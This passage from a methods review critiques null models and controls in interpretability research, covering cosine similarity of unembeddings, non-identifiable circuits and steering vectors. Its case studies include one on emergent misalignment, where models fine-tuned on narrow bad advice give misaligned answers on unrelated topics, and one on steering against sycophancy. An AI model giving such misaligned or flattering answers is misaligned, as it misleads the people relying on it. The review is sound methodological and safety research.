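A feature passes if S exceeds 1.96 and ΔL_t is positive. The team took the 150 most enriched features from each of four SAEs, and 405 of these 600 had enough data and suitable controls, meaning features with similar activity but a different concept. The pass rate was 45% for enriched features and 0.5% for controls. The control rate is low partly because a majority of a feature's three controls had to pass. With one control per feature, it is 2%, close to the 2.5% that noise alone would produce at this threshold. Enrichment is therefore good evidence that a feature affects its token, even though more than half of the enriched features failed.

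Those failures could mean that the features lack the effect or that the test misses it. To measure the test's sensitivity, the team removed directions that should matter by construction, the gradients of the token's score with respect to the activations. On Pythia-160M, the test found an effect for 90% of these directions and 40% of the enriched features. If real features' effects were as easy to detect as those of the gradients, about 44% of the enriched features (0.40/0.90) would have one. The true share could be higher, because real features may have weaker effects than directions chosen for their influence.

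This check failed on Pythia-410M. At layer 8, removing the gradient direction usually harmed predictions of the token less than it harmed other predictions, and the test detected only 7% of these directions. The test's sensitivity at that layer is unknown, so we can infer little from the failure of 58% of the enriched features there.

The support rate also depended on the intervention. Adding a feature where it was inactive, rather than ablating it, supported 65% of the 405 features, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%. The addition test had no matched controls, so some of the 65% may be a general effect of disturbing the model. The team also revised several steps of the ablation analysis after seeing its first results, but the original version gave similar rates (46% for enriched features and 7% for controls).

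### Cosines that the predictions do not determine

For unembeddings, even a perfect cosine may say nothing about a model's predictions. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves this for any classifier that uses the softmax, the function that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. With final activation f and unembeddings g,

P(token a) = exp(f·g_a) / Σⱼ exp(f·gⱼ)

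Adding one vector c to every unembedding multiplies every exponential by exp(f·c). This factor cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the angles between the unembeddings change. For any two tokens a and b with different unembeddings, choosing c = −(g_a + g_b)/2 makes the two vectors opposites. Choosing c = g_b − 2g_a turns them into g_b − g_a and 2(g_b − g_a), which point the same way.

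A model with two dimensions and three tokens shows both cases. The last column gives the scores for the activation f = (2, 1).

| Added vector c | cat | dog | car | Cosine of cat and dog | Scores for cat, dog and car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 2, 1, −3 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | −1 | 0.5, −0.5, −4.5 |
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−3, 0) | 1 | −1, −2, −6 |

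In every row, the probabilities are 72.7% for "cat", 26.8% for "dog" and 0.5% for "car". A null test cannot fix the problem. The right c gives any chosen pair of tokens a cosine of 1, the maximum, so that pair is at least as similar as every random pair, and the predictions do not change.

Subtracting the mean unembedding removes this freedom, because the mean shifts by c too. Even then, as Nielsen points out, the cosine doesn't determine when two tokens are probable. The first row of the example is already centered, and "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular, yet the activation (3, 3) gives each of them a probability of almost 50%. Fixing the lengths doesn't help either. Two unembeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 differ by a vector of length 0.14, so an activation with a component of 50 in the direction of that vector makes one token more than a thousand times as probable as the other.

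Nielsen and Grivas (2026) show in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the cosines between all differences of unembeddings, such as g_cat − g_dog, determine which rankings of the tokens a softmax model can produce. These differences do not change when all unembeddings shift together. In classifiers that accept or reject each label separately, such as word2vec, the ordinary cosines determine which combinations of labels are possible. Nielsen and Grivas conclude that it is misleading to interpret the cosines without reference to the classifier.

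Because of the proof, a high cosine between two words' raw unembeddings is weak evidence that a model treats the words alike. The shift also affects searches that rank tokens by their cosine with a direction v. It does not change rankings by dot product, because it adds the same amount, v·c, to every token's score. But that amount differs between directions, so a max-statistic test that compares v's highest score with those of null directions should use centered unembeddings. Park and colleagues' whitening begins with centering, so the shift does not affect their results.

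This proof does not cover cosines between hidden activations, steering vectors or SAE features, or CKA between hidden layers. But as Cain (2026) notes, hidden layers have the same freedom that led Park and colleagues to whiten the unembeddings, because the next weights can undo an invertible linear map. In many transformers this freedom is smaller, because the network divides each vector by its length before the next computation. A general linear map changes those lengths unevenly, so the next weights can no longer undo it exactly. They can still undo rotations, but rotations leave cosines unchanged.

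### Several explanations that fit equally well

The unembedding proof is an instance of non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations for a tiny network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could run every circuit, or part of the network, by itself. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly, each with an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

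All 85 circuits have perfect accuracy, so if one beats a randomized network on accuracy, they all do, and the test gives no reason to prefer one over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore calls correcting for such artifacts "a low bar".

The vectors in similarity claims have the same problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically distinct vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour. As a simple case, suppose v steers a model, and u is a perpendicular vector of the same length that later layers ignore. Then v + u and v − u steer the model identically, although their cosine is 0. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work differently. According to the paper, steering itself still works, and the limitation is "representational,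 not functional".

It is less clear how far non-uniqueness extends in large networks. Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when one network had to learn up to four functions at once, and language models learn far more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) nevertheless found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also obtained different circuits by varying defensible choices of analysis, but reports that they were not functionally interchangeable. If so, further experiments could tell them apart.

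*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" often changed the preferred answer, in this example from Scar to Simba. Among the questions where copying the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Random groups of 12 neurons never changed the answer, so the selected groups pass that null test, but the test does not identify which neurons are responsible.

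### How far interventions narrow the choice

One reply is that interventions and predictions on new data can eliminate most of the rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which interventions eliminate all of them. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to pick one over the other. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

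New inputs alone would not have helped in this example, because both one-node circuits predict the output correctly for every possible X. The predictions must be about interventions that the researcher did not use to choose the explanation. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining explanations, and redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts. The 159 matches in the tiny network had already passed every intervention in their test.

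Interventions also need suitable null models. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Zeroing random neurons, which controls for damage to any 12 neurons, had almost no effect. A second control replaced the 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals, to account for everything those questions have in common. This also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed something the model needed for the task in general, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. LLaMA2 similarly needed its massive activations to be large but not to vary.

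Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of accepting several explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone control it. This is reasonable for a steering vector meant only to make a model more polite. It does not justify calling the vector the model's representation of politeness, because that would imply the alternatives are wrong. When the evidence cannot separate the alternatives, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

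## Which controls recent papers report and omit

Six studies from 2026 show how researchers choose controls. Each bases part of its conclusion on a similarity score or a random control. The studies were chosen because their controls are instructive, so they can't be used to estimate how common any practice is.

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a steering vector made from sentences also works on pictures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why a model fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow bad advice also misbehaves on unrelated topics. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses words to describe neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) adds several steering vectors to a model at once. The other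 two are the retriever study by Huang and colleagues and the sycophancy test by Luo and colleagues.

| Study and claim | Statistic | Null model | Null draws | Correction for search | What the test lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues: text and image vectors for a concept align | Cosine | Isotropic directions | Formula only | None | Pairs of different concepts |
| Nadaf: four topics share a persona subspace | Squared cosine between subspaces | Isotropic subspaces | Formula, checked by simulation | Not needed (dimensions fixed in advance) | Covariance-matched subspaces |
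| Nadaf: removing the subspace prevents misalignment | Share of misaligned answers | Random subspace of equal dimension | 1 | Not needed (subspace fixed in advance) | A subspace that carries as much of the activations |
| Huang and colleagues: machine-written text shifts towards "relevant" | Cosine | Isotropic directions; sign flips | Formula; 1,000 | Average over datasets | Human paraphrases |
| Lad and colleagues: words and neural activity group neurons alike | Correlation between similarity matrices | Shuffled neuron labels | 10,000 | None, but every p is below 0.0001 | Different photographs for each space |
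| Lad and colleagues: descriptions yield images that drive neurons | Share of neurons with extreme responses | Random photographs | One set | Same spatial search | Best of equally many photographs |
| Deng: vectors promote their own vocabulary | Share of prompts | Random vectors of equal length | 3 seeds | Words picked on 3 prompts | Vectors from unrelated statements |
| Luo and colleagues: a vector reduces sycophancy | Preference between two answers | Three kinds of random vector | 320 of each | Corrected for three baselines | Sensitivity of the per-item test |

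The gap in the last row could not reverse the verdict, because Luo and colleagues' vector had already failed on its mean effect.

### Cosines divided by 1/√d

Zeng and colleagues tested three models that generate text and pictures with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they made one vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They divided the cosine between the two vectors by 1/√d. In the middle layers of UniAR, one of the models, 1/√d is 0.016. The cosine was 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion and 0.14 for chaos, or 39, 30 and 9 standard deviations above zero.

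They report anisotropy separately. Two random text activations in those layers have an average cosine of 0.75, and a text and an image activation average 0.65. As they point out, this shared component cancels in the steering vectors, but uneven variance does not. If the steering vectors effectively occupied 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines by chance would be 0.1. The cosine for emotion would then be about 5 standard deviations above zero instead of 30, and the cosine for chaos would be 1.4 above.

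Comparing the text vector for one concept with the image vector for a different concept would directly measure the spread of similarities expected by chance. Eight concepts give 56 such pairs per layer, and the vectors already exist.

The published numbers suggest that the strong alignments would survive. Size and left–right position, which transferred worst, had cosines between −0.02 and 0.03 in the middle layers of all three models. If the chance standard deviation were 0.1, six values that small would occur less than once in a thousand times. This evidence is indirect because the chance spread depends on where each vector lies. Weaker alignments, such as chaos, remain uncertain. Correcting for the number of comparisons matters less, because 30 of the 42 cosines in UniAR and Liquid, another of the models, exceeded two standard deviations, when about one would be expected under the isotropic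 null.

A second claim, that vectors with higher cosines transfer better, has weaker support. In UniAR, the rank correlation between the cosine and how well text vectors worked on pictures was 0.76 (p < 0.001). The 21 data points are seven concepts at three ranges of layers, and the three points for each concept come from the same sentences and pictures. If those three points only repeated one another, the sample size would be seven, and 0.76 would fall just short of the 0.79 needed for p = 0.05. A permutation test that keeps each concept's three points together would show whether the correlation is significant.

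The correlation also depends on how success is measured. The main score divides a transferred vector's effect by the effect of a vector made in the target medium. The correlation was significant in three of six combinations of model and transfer direction with that score, but in only one when success was measured by the transferred vector's effect alone.

Neither gap affects the paper's main finding, which comes from steering the models. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered an average of 84% of the effect that image vectors had on pictures.

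Uneven variance is less of a concern for Huang and colleagues' results because their three alignment measures were also significant against 1,000 sign flips. When they examined the text collections separately, a few fell near or below their threshold of three isotropic standard deviations.

Neither null establishes what the shared direction represents. In most collections the machine-written passages were shorter than the human ones, by up to 19%, and any careful rewriting might shift an embedding similarly. Human paraphrases would test whether rewriting alone produces the shift. The results could change the interpretation of the direction from "machine-written" to "edited", but probably not the finding that retrievers prefer the machine-written passages. When the team made the machine versions longer than the originals, the preference shrank, often substantially, but persisted on most datasets.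 Removing the direction from the embeddings also roughly halved the preference.

### Three nulls in the misalignment study

Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. For each of four topics (medicine, finance, sport and code), the four main directions of the activation differences formed a subspace. The average squared cosine between the topics' subspaces was 0.513. For random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, it is 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the observed overlap is 657 times chance.

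The same procedure gave 0.801 for contrasts in writing style and 0.455 for contrasts in subject matter, which are 1,025 and 582 times chance. Any consistent contrast apparently exceeds this null by a factor of hundreds, so we can learn little about personas from the figure of 657. A covariance-matched null would probably reduce all three multiples, but it would not change the conclusion much, because style and subject matter already provide a more relevant comparison.

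Nadaf therefore also tested whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. Their overlap was 0.182, so most of the persona subspace lies outside it. Nadaf then pooled the four persona and four style subspaces and regrouped them at random, which can be done in 70 ways, and reported a p-value of 0.015. But the overlap stays the same when the two groups swap names, so the true grouping counts twice and an exact p-value cannot be below 2/70, or 0.029. The result is still significant at the 0.05 level.

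A second similarity claim has a better baseline. Three models, fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. The isotropic chance level is 0.014. Instead of relying on that level, Nadaf ran random adapters, which are small sets of added weights like those that fine-tuning trains, through the same calculation. They scored 0.11 because the calculation removes a common direction from all three models and leaves correlated remainders. The observed 0.90 is far above both levels, but a similarity of 0.10 would have been well above the isotropic level and still no higher than the random adapters' score.

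The clearest failure of an analytic null involves the first step of training. Nadaf measured how much one training step on insecure code raises the model's preference for harmful over harmless answers to unrelated questions. The statistic is the cosine between that step and the gradient of the preference, the direction in which the preference rises fastest. The standard deviation expected by chance is again one over the square root of the number of dimensions. With about 10¹⁰ trained parameters, that is 0.00001.

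The step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192, nearly 2,000 standard deviations above zero. The cosine was higher for a step on harmless chat (0.0233) and for a step on the insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed (0.0316). Exceeding the analytic null therefore does not show that insecure code has any special connection with harmful behaviour.

A network with random weights would be a poor replacement for the formula. It has no learned preference between harmful and harmless answers, so a training step could change little except the probabilities of tokens that appear in both the code and the answers.

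Nadaf relied on a matched comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version raised the preference more in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and a sign-flip test gave p of about 0.0001. The difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared. It also did not predict behaviour. After 375 steps, models trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the teaching version.

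### One random subspace and three random seeds

Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. The control used only one random subspace, so the comparison's p-value cannot be below 1/2 by the usual formula.

Drawing more random subspaces would hardly help, because each would remove very little of the activation. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace may contain far more. Nadaf acknowledges that the study has no control that removes the same share as the persona subspace.

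Such a control could change the conclusion, because removing any large component might stop the model from learning the bad advice, and the removal did eliminate the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. Other evidence points towards the persona subspace itself. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, whereas a random vector of the same length produced none. That control was also a single isotropic draw, but because the lengths matched, the size of the disturbance cannot explain the difference.

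An intervention can make a null less important. In Nadaf's experiment, the persona subspace had a mean cosine of 0.565 with the model's "assistant direction", which suggests that removing the subspace might simply damage the model's usual assistant behaviour. Nadaf could test this without deciding how high 0.565 is, by repeating the experiment with the assistant direction taken out of the subspace. The model again gave no misaligned answers.

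Deng makes vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism in Qwen3.5-4B by subtracting the activations of one neutral prompt from those of three different statements. The cosines between these vectors were 0.74–0.87. Subtracting the same prompt would give about 0.5 even for unrelated concepts, and the cosine would be higher still because the neutral prompt is a task while the statements are declarations. Vectors made the same way from unrelated statements would show how much of the similarity comes from this method. Deng uses the cosines to explain why the vectors interfere when added together, and that explanation holds whatever causes the overlap.

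The semantic claim is less secure. Deng listed the 50 tokens whose scores each vector raised most. He then added three vectors at once and counted how often, across 50 prompts, the listed tokens became more probable. Across two scenarios with three vectors each, the rates were 58–88%, averaging about 77%. Random vectors from three seeds averaged 48% but ranged from 10% to 76%.

If each prompt were an independent coin toss, a rate of 76% (38 of 50 prompts) would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.00015, even though the vector is random. Testing more prompts therefore cannot replace testing more vectors. Two of the six real rates, 58% and 70%, lie within the random range. With three seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

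Deng concludes that the shift in probability is "causally attributable to the expert vectors' semantic structure". More seeds could weaken or strengthen the evidence that these vectors differ from random ones. Attributing the difference to meaning would also require a comparison with vectors from unrelated statements, because vectors from real sentences may affect a model more consistently than random directions do, whatever the sentences are about.

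### Shuffling neurons instead of matrix entries

Lad and colleagues studied 438 neurons in V1, an early area of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, a later one. For each neuron, they used a neural network trained to predict its responses to find the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, with the strongest predicted response. They then represented the neuron by the average vector of eight of these photographs in several spaces, including neural activity, image-model embeddings and caption embeddings.

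Each space gives a matrix of similarities between all pairs of neurons, and the test statistic is the correlation between two such matrices. In V4, neural activity correlated at 0.52 with the image embeddings and 0.36 with the captions.

For the null, they shuffled the neuron labels of one matrix, which moves its rows and columns together. They explain that shuffling individual entries would destroy the matrix's structure and make the null "implausibly easy". The entries are not independent because a neuron that prefers unusual photographs, for example, has low similarity with most other neurons, so its row is low overall.

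With 438 neurons there are 95,703 pairs. Shuffling the entries separately would give the correlation a standard deviation of 1/√95,703, or about 0.003, and a 95th percentile of about 0.005. Shuffling the neurons, which is the proper null, gave 95th percentiles of up to 0.032 in V1. A correlation of 0.02 would be about 6 standard deviations above zero under the entry shuffle but could be unremarkable under the neuron shuffle. The correlations that Lad and colleagues discuss are 0.23 or higher, so both nulls would lead to the same conclusion here.

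Neither shuffle controls for the photographs. All the spaces use the same eight photographs per neuron, so two neurons with similar photographs will look alike in any space that gives similar pictures similar vectors. Even an untrained image network might do that. The team set aside the other seven photographs but used them only to order the rows and columns, which changes how the matrices look but does not affect their correlation.

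A stricter test would use seven photographs for one space and eight for the other. This would probably lower the correlations but not eliminate them. Predicted responses to newly generated images still correlated with the original activity at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1.

Lad and colleagues had a language model describe what each neuron responds to, turned the description into 15 images, and rotated, shifted and rescaled each image to find the strongest predicted response. As a control for the generated images, they ran the same search on random photographs. In V4, the generated images drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images, compared with 8.8% for random photographs.

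According to the results caption, the first figure refers to each neuron's best generated image. Even without a spatial search, the best of 15 random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile for 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The reported 8.8% is far below that, so it presumably describes a typical photograph, unless the caption is wrong and both figures describe typical images.

If the baseline describes a typical photograph but the score for generated images doesn't describe a typical generated image, the V4 result would probably still hold. The generated images drove 84.4% of V4 neurons above the 99th percentile, whereas picking the best of 15 random photographs would put 14% there, before accounting for the spatial search. The claim about suppression in V1 is less secure. The generated images drove 56.6% of V1 neurons below the 5th percentile, barely more than the 54% expected from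 picking the best of 15 random photographs. They drove 47.8% below the 1st percentile, compared with an expected 14%, so some effect may remain, but the spatial search would raise the chance rates further.

### Why researchers leave controls out

One reason papers omit controls is the computation required. In Nadaf's removal experiment, each additional random subspace requires another fine-tuning run and another set of answers to judge, and a p-value of 0.05 takes 19 subspaces. Zeng and colleagues tried ten non-zero steering strengths on 20 prompts, so one random vector at one range of layers would require 200 generated outputs in each medium, and 19 vectors would require 3,800. Luo and colleagues could use 960 directions partly because their score needs no generated text. Other controls require human labour, such as paraphrasing thousands of passages in the case of Huang and colleagues.

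Researchers also haven't agreed on a null model. The isotropic formula needs no extra computation, has a known spread and involves no choices. Stricter baselines require decisions that readers can dispute, such as which concepts count as unrelated or how much of the activations a random subspace should capture. They can also be harder to interpret, as sign randomization was in Luo and colleagues' test.

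Two of the omitted controls would take only minutes to compute because the data already existed. Zeng and colleagues had the vectors for 56 comparisons between different concepts, and Lad and colleagues had seven spare photographs per neuron. These controls were more likely omitted because running them is not yet standard practice than because of the computation required.
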